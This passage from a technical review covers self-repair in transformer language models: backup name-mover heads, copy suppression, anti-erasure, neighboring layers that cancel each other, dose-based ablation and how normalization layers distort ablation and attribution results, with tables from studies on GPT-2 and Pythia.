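Later work extends the finding to other models. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair between attention scores, the numbers that enter the softmax, in Gemma-2 2B, two Llama-3.2 models and two Qwen-2.5 models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examines networks that make predictions from tables of data. When a researcher skips, repeats or swaps layers, performance drops and then recovers in the layers that follow, but one of the networks, TabPFN(2.5),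 typically doesn't recover from changes to its early layers.

The clearest evidence about model size comes from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), which returns to indirect object identification in six Pythia models. These models suit the comparison because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. The paper targets retrieval heads, which attend either from the last position to the correct name or from the repeated name to its first mention.

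Removing ten such heads affects some models more than others, so Gupta and colleagues adjusted the intervention on each model until it removed roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They chose these interventions using one set of prompts and tested them on 2,000 new ones. The intact models all have a logit difference of about 4 to 5. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share restored |
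|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 (a rise) | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 (a rise) | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 (a rise) | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models did slightly better after losing the heads, whereas the two largest recovered only about a third of the loss. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% recovery in a model nearly the same size as Pythia-6.9B. But they ablated whole layers, used factual prompts and measured a different quantity, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The difference between them shows that a recovery rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

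Gupta and colleagues split the recovery into three parts that sum to it exactly: weaker suppression of the correct name, larger contributions from all the remaining heads and MLPs, and a change in the final normalization. When they removed the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the network recovered 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits and the remaining heads and MLPs for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

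Larger models still have backup heads. In Pythia-12B, freezing the heads that respond most helpfully raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88, even though the net response of all the remaining heads was tiny. A single head accounted for 90% of the helpful response from attention at 1B, compared with 34 heads at 12B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that many small responses may partly cancel out in larger models, but they haven't tested this.

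### Neighboring layers that undo each other

The studies above removed something and looked for a reaction. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) began with intact models. It compared the vectors that different layers write to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

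In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of neighboring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and for some pairs it was as low as −0.4. If both layers write vectors of equal magnitude, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, would almost never have a similarity below −0.1.

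Patrawala and colleagues then scaled the copy of one layer's output that the next layer received, from zero to double its normal strength. The next layer's opposition grew and shrank almost in proportion. When they scaled the output to zero, the similarity often became positive, meaning that the next layer wrote some of the missing content itself. This compensation was strongest in the earlier layers.

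They also estimated how the next layer responds to different directions in its input. For many of the directions in which the first layer writes most strongly, the next layer subtracts about one unit for each unit it receives, so an ablation that removed one unit would leave the stream nearly unchanged after that layer. Along other directions, the next layer adds about half a unit for each unit it receives, so removing one unit would lower the stream by about one and a half units.

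Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, deletes the wrong ones. For example, a layer processing the last part of "1,808,202" might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might delete two of them. They say they have not tested this idea.

### Does ablation create the repair?

An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce and that training never prepared it for. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally, but became more cautious after tracing part of the effect to the final normalization, which rescales whatever remains after an ablation. They warn that more of the observed repair may be a side effect of unnatural inputs.

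Backup heads respond to the loss of particular heads, not to any equally strong disturbance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the model's output. When they removed the real name movers, their method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. When they removed the matched sets instead, it did so only 40% of the time, which is no better than chance.

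Using pairs of true and false statements, Ahmad and colleagues moved one or two important neurons from their value on one statement towards their value on the other, and in some runs far beyond it. They claim a linear response only between the two values, a range the neurons naturally cover. Within that range, as the signal in the earlier neurons weakened, 52 of 81 later neurons and similar units across four models shifted towards supporting the correct verdict, and 16 shifted the other way. Compensation therefore appears even when the altered values are ordinary. The model's overall state was still not entirely natural, because the rest of the run came from the original statement.

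Repair also occurs after quantization, in which a model's weights are stored at lower precision, as companies often do to make it cheaper to run. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using a deliberately crude method. The heads stayed active but lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, while the output fell by only 0.54. With a better method, about 55% of the loss reached the output in the 410M model and 91% in the 12B model, so repair after quantization also shrinks with model size.

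The results on neighboring layers support the same conclusion, since the opposition exists before anyone intervenes. Ablation therefore seems to reveal a real dependence between layers. The measured amount of repair is less reliable, because it depends on the replacement value and on how far that value takes the network from its usual states.

### Why networks trained without dropout repair themselves

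Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small has backup heads because of dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that a network learns not to rely on any one of them. Dropout is similar to ablation, so a spare name mover head would help the network during training.

McGrath and colleagues say they disproved the hypothesis that dropout causes self-repair, because they found self-repair in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without any dropout. Their result shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout may still have strengthened it in GPT-2. Dropout may also affect some kinds of compensation differently from others. Patrawala and colleagues found no opposition between neighboring layers in two of their seven model families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, and they tentatively connect this to dropout. This is weak evidence at most, because there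 are so few families and they differ in many other ways.

In a model trained without dropout, self-repair looks like a waste of parameters, because no components are removed when people use the model. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components. An update that improves one behavior could damage a head that another behavior needs, and redundancy would then reduce the loss in performance. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that they have no direct evidence for it.

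Another possibility is that self-repair arises without training ever having selected for it. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the next token and each layer reduces the remaining error. Under this hypothesis, if an early head has already moved the right name, a later head that could do the same has nothing left to correct. If the early head is removed, the error remains and the later head acts on it.

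Their evidence includes heads that respond to their own output. When they added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium back into the stream that the head reads, its direct effect shrank, and larger multiples shrank it more. The head behaves as if its contribution were no longer needed. The backup heads that move names on general text also fit the hypothesis, but the apparent lack of repair for induction heads counts against it, at least as an account of every head.

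Gupta and colleagues propose a related explanation for lost erasure. They measured the logit difference after each layer, as if the model stopped there. In the four smaller Pythia models, it rose above its final value and then fell, which suggests that later layers correct an overconfident guess. When an ablation weakens the guess, the later layers have less to correct. At 6.9B and 12B, the logit difference was highest at the end. Heads that suppress the leading name removed about 1.1 logits at 410M and only 0.2 at 12B, so larger models have less suppression to lose, which fits their weaker repair. They also tracked four of the models through training and found that the overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together. They did not alter the training, so they can't say whether one caused the other.

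Training on a task can change how well a network compensates for the removal of a particular head. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, during fine-tuning on the IOI task, self-repair of head 9.9 increased steadily until it shifted abruptly. Fine-tuning could add redundancy or make later heads better at correcting errors, so this result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

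Robustness can also arise without any training against damage. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and then corrupted the input. With 40% of the positions corrupted, their larger model still continued about half of the sequences correctly, since the remaining numbers were enough to infer the rule. Ablating all eight heads in any one layer also left accuracy close to normal on average. Recovering from corrupted input differs from recovering from a missing head, but a network that has learned to use several sources for the same answer would be better able to do both.

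## Whether compensation is switched on or was there all along

Researchers disagree about whether an ablation activates the components that compensate for it. Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads in GPT-2 small as dormant until someone removes the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components already respond to an earlier component's signal in the intact model, at a fixed rate, and that an ablation only changes the size of that signal.

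The toy network with A and B can behave either way. Suppose the input is 3, so A is 3, and a researcher lowers A step by step. The table shows what B adds to the output under two possible equations.

| Equation for B | A = 3 (intact) | A = 2 | A = 1 | A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = max(0, 1 − A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B = 1 − A | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With the max, B adds nothing until A falls below 1. Without it, B opposes A in the intact network, and that opposition shrinks by one unit for every unit A loses. Ablating A leaves B at 1 either way, so measuring only the ablated network can't distinguish the two equations.

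### Copy suppression and anti-erasure

Researchers understand two mechanisms of compensation fairly well, and in both of them the compensating component is active from the start.

One of them is copy suppression. Callum McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had classed as a negative name mover. They found, as Ahmad and colleagues summarize it, that the head suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. On an indirect object prompt, it would work like this:

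1. Earlier heads, such as name mover 9.9, write "Mary" into the stream at the last position.
2. Head 10.7 computes its query from that stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "Mary", so the head attends there.
3. The head's V and O matrices turn what it reads into a vector that lowers the score of "Mary".

Suppose the head lowers the score by 2 logits per unit of attention and gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.6, so it subtracts 1.2 logits. If a researcher ablates the name movers and the attention weight falls to 0.2, the head subtracts only 0.4 logits, and the output recovers 0.8 logits even though the head's matrices have not changed.

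The other mechanism involves MLP neurons. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda explain it with an early component P that adds x to a token's score and a later component N that responds to P's output by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating P removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3x. They call this loss of opposition anti-erasure. Anti-erasure requires N to respond to P. If a third component drove both of them, N would keep subtracting 0.7x after the ablation, and the score would fall by the full x.

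The neurons that help most when Rushing and Nanda ablate a head often work this way. In Pythia-160M, the last MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's score while its most helpful neuron was lowering it, so a researcher who looked only at whole layers would have missed that neuron's opposing effect.

Wang and colleagues described the backup name movers as heads that add almost nothing before an ablation and support the right answer afterwards. Neither mechanism explains this change.

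### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues call their method of finding such heads conditional co-ablation. For a chosen set S of components, such as the three name movers, it gives every other component u a score:

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u once S is gone) − E(effect of ablating u while S is present)

The effect is the change in the logit of every token in the vocabulary. E is the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gave it, averaged over prompts. For example, if two tokens each have a probability of one half and an ablation lowers one of their logits by 1, E is 0.25. Raising all logits equally gives 0, as it should, because the predictions don't change. E can be computed without knowing which answer is correct.

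The method compares two states of the network because a backup can look just like an irrelevant component in the intact model, as B and the idle component N did in the toy network. In the proof of this, the output is

Y = q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 when S is present and 0 when it is gone, and b is 1 unless someone ablates the backup. While q is 1, ablating b changes nothing and b has no gradient, and the same is true of a component that doesn't appear in the equation at all. Once q is 0, ablating b lowers Y from 1 to 0.

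The proof covers only facts about one component at a time, and the backups do leave traces in the intact model. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers in the intact model, which worked almost as well as their own method. Ranking heads by how much they attend from the last position to the correct name worked slightly better than their method, but a researcher has to know what name movers do before trying it.

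The interaction between two components is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of their separate effects. For three components, one also subtracts the interaction within each pair, and so on for larger sets. A second proof shows that the change in u's effect when S is removed equals the sum of u's interactions with every nonempty subset of S. If S consists of three name movers, the sum has seven terms.

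The terms for larger subsets can matter. Suppose the output is 1 if any of three components is working, and two of them form S. Ablating any one or two components changes nothing, so all the pairwise interactions are zero. Ablating all three lowers the output by 1, which is entirely a three-way interaction. In GPT-2 small, however, a version of the score that used only pairwise interactions identified the backups almost as well as the full score.

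This decomposition is an identity that holds for any network, so it can't show whether a backup was dormant. The score, however, favors dormant components. In the table above, with squared output standing in for E, the dormant B goes from 0 to 1 when A is removed and scores 1. The B that always opposed A goes from (−2)² = 4 to 1 and scores −3, although both versions have the same output once A is gone. A copy suppression head that only suppresses less after an ablation would rank near the bottom for the same reason.

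### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight documented backup name movers, with 133 other heads as distractors. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen distractor.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best of the gradient-based scores in the intact model | 0.665 |
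| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The ranking is good, but only four of the method's top eight heads are documented backups. Its success also depends on removing the right heads, since the AUC was only about 0.40 with the matched sets of three heads from the previous section.

They also tested whether the top eight heads complete the circuit. They kept only a proposed circuit's heads active, mean-ablated the rest, and then removed the name movers. Removing the name movers should reduce the logit difference as much in a complete circuit as in the full model, so the gap between the two losses measures incompleteness. The gap was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.24 with the method's top eight heads added, 0.50 with eight random heads added instead, and 0.30 for the full documented circuit.

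This evidence is weaker than it looks. The heads with the largest effects after the removal gave the smallest gap, 0.18, although that ranking is much worse at finding the backups. Another test compared removing the name movers together with the method's eight heads to removing them together with the documented backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, only modestly better than the 1.24 for random heads.

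Outside this circuit, the evidence is thinner. Across 12 cases involving four kinds of heads, the scores agreed only weakly with a separate measure of how much each head repaired (average rank correlation 0.12). In eight other models, after the main induction heads were removed, the method always beat random selection at finding what remained of the induction behavior. It beat the simpler approach of choosing the next-strongest induction heads in five of the eight.

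### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues start from the fact that ablating a component means setting it to some value, and different values leave different amounts of the original signal. Their prompts come in pairs of a true and a false statement that differ in one detail. Let a be a neuron's activation on the statement being tested, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to v then gives a dose of

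dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 removes what distinguishes true from false, and a dose of −1 sets the neuron to its value on the partner statement.

Suppose the neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4. Zero-ablating it on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −2, which reverses the signal more strongly than swapping the statements would. On the false statement, zero ablation gives (0 − 4)/(2 − 4) = +2, which strengthens the original signal. Researchers who zero-ablate the neuron on both statements would therefore be applying interventions with opposite effects without knowing it.

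In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the model's preference for the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gave these core neurons a range of doses and measured what later neurons and similar units contributed to the verdict at each dose. They did this by switching the later unit to the value it takes on the partner statement, with the core at the matching dose, and recording how much the preference for the correct verdict fell. They propose that

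contribution = own + gain × dose

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and the gain is fixed. A unit with a negative gain is a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is a relay. One counterweight in Mistral-7B has an own contribution of about −0.39 and a gain of −0.40. It lowers the correct verdict by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 when the core carries no signal, and by almost nothing when the signal is fully reversed. In an ablation study, this would look like repair, although the neuron has mostly just stopped opposing the verdict.

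Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 are counted as following the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. However, a unit is counted if its gain reliably differs from zero, and the test doesn't check whether its response is linear. Evidence for linearity comes from a separate experiment, in which lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 were used to predict contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A slightly curved fit had about a sixth of the squared error, but allowing for the curve hardly changed the gains. Both groups also ran controls to rule out normalization as the source of their results.

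The weights alone partly predict the gains. Units that read from the directions in which the core neurons write tend to have larger gains, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models. The weights predict only the order of the gains, not their size or sign. The prediction also correlates with a unit's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as with its gain, so it isn't specific to the gain.

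The study also covers only one true-or-false task, at a single position in the text. It examines units selected in advance because their weights favor or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other units. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses flatten and the law no longer applies.

### Both accounts on the same circuit

Ahmad and colleagues then applied their method to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 step by step towards their values on prompts with the two names exchanged. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that are in later layers, seven follow the law, which this time included a check that the response is nearly linear. All seven are counterweights. Copy suppression head 10.7 has the largest gain, −0.89, about seven times the next largest. The order of the gains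 is predicted by how well each head's query weights align with the name movers' output, but not by the alignment of its key and value weights, which fits the description of copy suppression above.

The data from Gong and colleagues show a similar split between backup heads and suppression. The team added up each group's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers.

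| Heads | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups supply slightly less than half of the recovery. The rest comes from heads that on balance worked against the correct name and then stopped. These include head 10.7, though the data don't show how much it contributes.

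The backups are also not fully dormant, since they contribute 0.57 logits in the intact model. Gong and colleagues reduced the output of the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much ablating a backup lowered the logit difference on average. The drop was 0.047 with the name movers intact, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104 with them fully removed. The increases are nearly equal, as a fixed gain would predict, and show no sign of a threshold.

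But averages can hide thresholds. If a head's response jumps from 0 to 1 at a dose that differs from prompt to prompt, and those doses are spread evenly over the range, its average response is a straight line even though its response on each prompt is a step. Ahmad and colleagues also fit their lines to averages, over several hundred pairs of prompts at each dose.

The two papers seem to disagree about head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues find a gain of −0.012, which they can't distinguish from zero. However, Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and measured direct effects, while Ahmad and colleagues altered two and measured total effects. When Ahmad and colleagues used a different reference value for the later heads, all ten had reliable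 gains, so the disagreement may come from the method.

The accounts conflict less than their vocabulary suggests. In the equation Y = q + (1 − q)b, ablating b lowers Y by 1 − q, which is linear in q, so a component can have no effect in the intact state and still have a fixed gain. The accounts differ only over components that don't respond to small changes in the signal and start responding past some point. Ahmad and colleagues concede that their results don't rule out such components. Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation therefore goes further than their evidence, especially since Rushing and Nanda found that repair varied widely between tokens of ordinary text. Varying doses could produce that variation, but testing this would require measuring the doses on such text.

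### What each account implies about modularity

On either account, the mechanism does not really change, because the weights stay the same and every component applies the same function as before. The accounts differ on which short descriptions of the components would still be accurate after an ablation.

If gains are fixed, researchers could measure them by slightly changing a signal in the intact model, draw an arrow for each gain, and predict the effect of a full ablation. The resulting diagram would be modular relative to interventions with doses between +1 and −1. If some components have thresholds, small changes will not reveal the arrows leading to them. The diagram will then fit the intact model but fail under ablation, like the reduced toy model with B = 0.

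Even a fixed gain can depend on more than one mechanism. The contribution of head 11.10, the other negative name mover, first fell and then rose as Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose. They suspected that much of the signal reached it through head 10.7. When they gave 10.7 the same doses as the two name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear, and its gain went from −0.07 to −0.27.

The original gain therefore mixed the name movers' direct influence on 11.10 with their influence through 10.7. The 7 in Z = 7X + W likewise mixed X's direct influence on Z with its influence through Y, and it was no longer correct when someone set Y. A gain measured with everything else free to respond can be stable under interventions on the name movers and still change under an intervention on another head. The other heads' gains changed much less, by factors between 0.73 and 1.08, so 11.10 may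 be an unusual case.

### An experiment to separate them

Removing a signal is a poor way to tell a dormant component from one with a fixed gain. In the toy network with an input of 1, B rises from 0 to 1 under either equation when A falls to 0. Raising A from 1 to 2 distinguishes them, because the dormant B stays at 0 while the fixed-gain B falls to −1.

Neither group tested doses above the normal signal. Researchers could do so by amplifying the name movers in GPT-2 small and measuring the backups' response. If the eight backups change at a constant rate, the figures in the table above imply that strengthening the name movers by a quarter would lower the backups' contribution from 0.57 to about 0.29. Doubling the name movers' output would lower it to about −0.54, meaning the backups would oppose the correct name. Heads that were nearly idle before the amplification would change little.

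Small increases would be more informative than doubling, which could push the network into states it never reaches on its own. The researchers would also need to plot the response separately for each prompt, since averages can hide thresholds. They would need to repeat the test with head 10.7 frozen, so that its influence on the backups in layer 11 isn't counted as part of their gains.

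## Normalization layers as a coupling among all components

Ablating a component can change what the others contribute even if a researcher freezes every later head and MLP at its old output. A transformer divides the residual stream by its length before each layer and again before the output. Removing one component changes that length, so the division scales everything left in the stream by a different factor.

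### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

GPT-2 and Pythia use a form of normalization called LayerNorm, while Llama uses a simpler form called RMSNorm. For a stream x with d entries,

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β, with μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ and σ = √((1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε)

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r, with r = √((1/d) Σ xᵢ² + ε)

Here γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by γ and adding β are simple enough to fold into the weights of neighboring layers, as Heimersheim (2024) explains in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. In both cases, this leaves a division by a number proportional to the stream's length.

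Since the stream x is the sum of the components' outputs c₁, c₂ and so on, its squared length is

|x|² = Σ |cᵢ|² + 2 Σ cᵢ · cⱼ, with the second sum over all pairs

Every component's output therefore affects the denominator. Suppose one component writes a vector of length 3 and another writes a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The stream has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so after the division the second component's output has length 4/5 = 0.8. If a researcher removes the first component, the stream has length 4 and the second component's output has length 4/4 = 1.

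Normalization connects two heads even if the directions they write to and read from never overlap. GPT-2 small normalizes the residual stream 25 times at each position, and a head in layer 0 contributes to the denominator in 24 of those normalizations. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that normalization makes each component affect almost every later one.

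### When normalization restores the output and when it harms it

Let a and b be the amounts that the first and second components write, with a = 3 and b = 4 in the intact network. The effect of removing the first component depends on how a token's score uses a and b. The table gives the score after normalization for four ways of using them.

| Score before normalization | Intact | a removed, denominator frozen at 5 | a removed, denominator free to change |
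|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| a + b | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| a + 3b | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| a − b | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

In the second row, normalization restores 0.2 of the 0.6 that the ablation removed. In the third row it restores the full loss, and in the fourth it increases the loss.

The general rule is short. Let L be the intact score, D the removed component's direct effect with the denominator frozen, and g the old length divided by the new one. With the denominator frozen, the score after ablation is L − D. With the denominator free, it is g(L − D). The difference is

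recovery due to normalization = (g − 1)(L − D)

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* derives a more general version that also covers resample ablation. When D is positive, normalization restores some of the lost output if the stream gets shorter and the remaining components favor the token on balance. Recovery is complete if g = L/(L − D), as in the third row, where 3/2.4 = 1.25. If the remaining components oppose the token, as in the fourth row, a shorter stream amplifies their opposition.

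Normalization also adds to the damage from an ablation when the ablation makes the stream longer, which can happen when the removed component was erasing part of what other components wrote. Suppose the other components write (0, 6) and an erasing component writes (3, −2). The intact stream is (3, 4), with length 5, and a score that adds the two normalized entries is 7/5 = 1.4. Removing the erasing component leaves (0, 6), with length 6. The score falls to 6/5 = 1.2 if the denominator is frozen at 5, and to 6/6 = 1.0 if it is recomputed.

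Deleting a component usually reduces the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is because components' outputs tend to align, especially on tokens where the ablated head strongly supports the right answer. For head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, they compared the final normalization layer's denominator before and after ablation on the 2% of tokens where the head had the highest direct effect. The denominator fell on about 91% of these tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation.

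Small changes in the normalization scale can matter because they multiply the whole logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a token's logit and the other components add 15. If removing the head reduces the residual stream's norm by 2%, normalization adds back about 0.3, more than half of what the head supplied. Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization can respond to an ablated head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda nevertheless found that zero-ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit even on tokens where the head was supporting it.

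### How much of self-repair is due to normalization?

Three studies give quite different answers, partly because they measure different things.

Rushing and Nanda measured the total self-repair after ablating a single head, subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs, and attributed the remainder to the final normalization. They expressed this remainder as a share of the head's direct effect on each token, clipped to between 0 and 100%. The share averaged around 30% in many layers of most of the models they tested.

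Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe the 30% figure as a share of self-repair, but it is a share of the head's direct effect. If later components and normalization together restored half of that effect, normalization's 30% would be 60% of the repair. Without the limits, some averages ran to thousands of percent in either direction. Rushing and Nanda concede that, because of the limits, the figure may partly reflect normalization restoring more than the head's whole direct effect on 30% of the tokens. They treat it as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

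Ahmad and colleagues found that the final normalization alone could account for no more than 4.5% of the change in a later neuron's contribution. If only the denominator changed, a contribution E would be multiplied by a factor g, a change of (g − 1)E. On true statements, one neuron in Gemma contributed −1.42 to the correct verdict in the intact model and +0.47 when the core neurons took their values from the matching false statement. The measured g was 0.997, so normalization could account for only (0.997 − 1) × (−1.42), or about 0.004, of the rise of 1.89. It also can't explain the change of sign, since g is always positive.

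They checked three neurons in three models this way. In half of the cases, normalization would have pushed the contribution in the wrong direction, and in the others it explained between 0.2% and 4.5% of the change. The 4.5% comes from an intervention far beyond the neurons' natural values. Within the natural range, normalization explained at most 0.6%.

This calculation rescales only the neuron's contribution in the intact model, but normalization also rescales whatever the neuron adds after the intervention. Under the strongest intervention in Llama, where g was 1.157, the neuron's contribution on true statements went from −0.04 to +0.17. Dividing 0.17 by 1.157 gives about 0.147, so by this estimate normalization accounts for roughly 11% of the change. That share is still small and the case is extreme, but 4.5% isn't a strict upper limit.

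Gong and colleagues recorded every normalization denominator in GPT-2 small during an intact run and reused those values in runs with the name movers removed. The backup heads kept 81% of the growth in their ablation effects, so about a fifth of that growth came from normalization. Freezing the denominators also made the backup heads easier to find, raising the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. The other heads' effects had shown almost no average growth without freezing, but they shrank with the denominators frozen.

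Their measure is especially sensitive to normalization because it squares changes in the logits. If the norm of the residual stream falls by 10%, every remaining direct contribution grows by a factor of 1.11, and its square by 1.23. A head that has not responded to the intervention can then look like a weak backup.

The type of intervention also matters. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with an unrelated one and Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with zero, and both usually shorten the stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with its value on an opposite statement, which removes nothing. If this adds an amount s of the neuron's output direction w to the stream h, the new squared length is

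|h + sw|² = |h|² + 2s(h · w) + s²|w|²

The middle term can be negative, but the last term is always positive and grows faster, so large interventions eventually increase the norm of the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization affects the results of deletion studies and say their check does not cover deletions.

The choice of output probably also contributes, because recovery is proportional to the remaining score in the formula above. Rushing and Nanda measured the correct token's logit relative to the average over the whole vocabulary, whereas Ahmad and colleagues measured the gap between true and false answers. That gap is usually smaller, because the false answer is also well above the average, so normalization has less to amplify.

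### Neurons that act through the denominator

Some neurons affect the output almost entirely by changing the stream's length. In the first row of the table, the first component adds nothing to the numerator of the token's score, so its direct effect is zero when the denominator is frozen. Removing it still raises the score from 0.8 to 1.0 because the stream becomes shorter.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons like this in the last MLP layer of several models. Earlier researchers had called them entropy neurons and noticed that they had large output weights but barely affected any particular logit. Training penalizes large weights, which suggests that the neurons do something useful.

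GPT-2 small's output matrix maps the residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers, to 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in these directions. An active entropy neuron increases the stream's norm, so the final normalization shrinks all the logits by the same factor and the model becomes less confident without changing its top prediction. If removing the neuron reduced the norm from 5 to 4, a lead of 4 logits over a rival token would become a lead of 5, and the odds would go from about 55 to 1 to about 148 to 1.

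To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with its mean and measured the change in the model's loss, which is the average negative log-probability it gives to the correct next token. They then repeated this with the final normalization layer's denominator held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, they differed substantially, and in some cases the effect with the denominator held fixed was a small fraction of the total. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

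Training could plausibly favor entropy neurons because they lower a model's confidence when it is continuing a passage that repeats earlier text, which limits the penalty if the repetition breaks off. The denominator is part of this mechanism, so a researcher who always freezes it would conclude that the neurons do almost nothing.

### Language models without normalization

If normalization did much of a model's computation, removing it should hurt performance substantially. Heimersheim replaced the normalization denominators in GPT-2 small with constants equal to their average values. Replacing them in all layers at once broke the model irreparably, but replacing them one layer at a time while continuing to train the model worked. After about 500 million tokens of this training, the loss on The Pile was 2.90, compared with 2.85 for a model that had the same extra training and kept its normalization.

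Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a version of The Pile without unusual tokens, removing normalization raised the loss by between 0.03 and 0.10, and training for longer did not close the gap. On the unfiltered text, the largest model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130 because the model was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Its median loss hardly changed. They also confirmed that the confidence neurons were inactive in the models without normalization.

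The final normalization seems to matter for a different reason from the others. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove that with the final normalization, a model cannot lower its loss just by scaling up its final residual stream. Without it, a model that already ranks the right token first can always lower its loss by scaling up all its logits. In small models trained on simple stories, they gradually removed the normalization inside the layers, which raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. When they also removed the final normalization, the logits grew rapidly unless a training penalty kept the norm of the residual stream near a target.

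Baroni and colleagues also tested how this affected attribution. In GPT-2 small, they compared direct logit attribution, which uses the frozen denominator, with the change in the logits after subtracting a head's output from the final stream and normalizing again. They count the change in the denominator as part of the direct effect, whereas Stolfo and colleagues leave it out. On average, direct logit attribution differed from the measured change in the logits by 49% of the size of that change. The second row of the table shows an error of about this size, since attribution assigns 0.6 to the first component but removing it lowers the score by 0.4.

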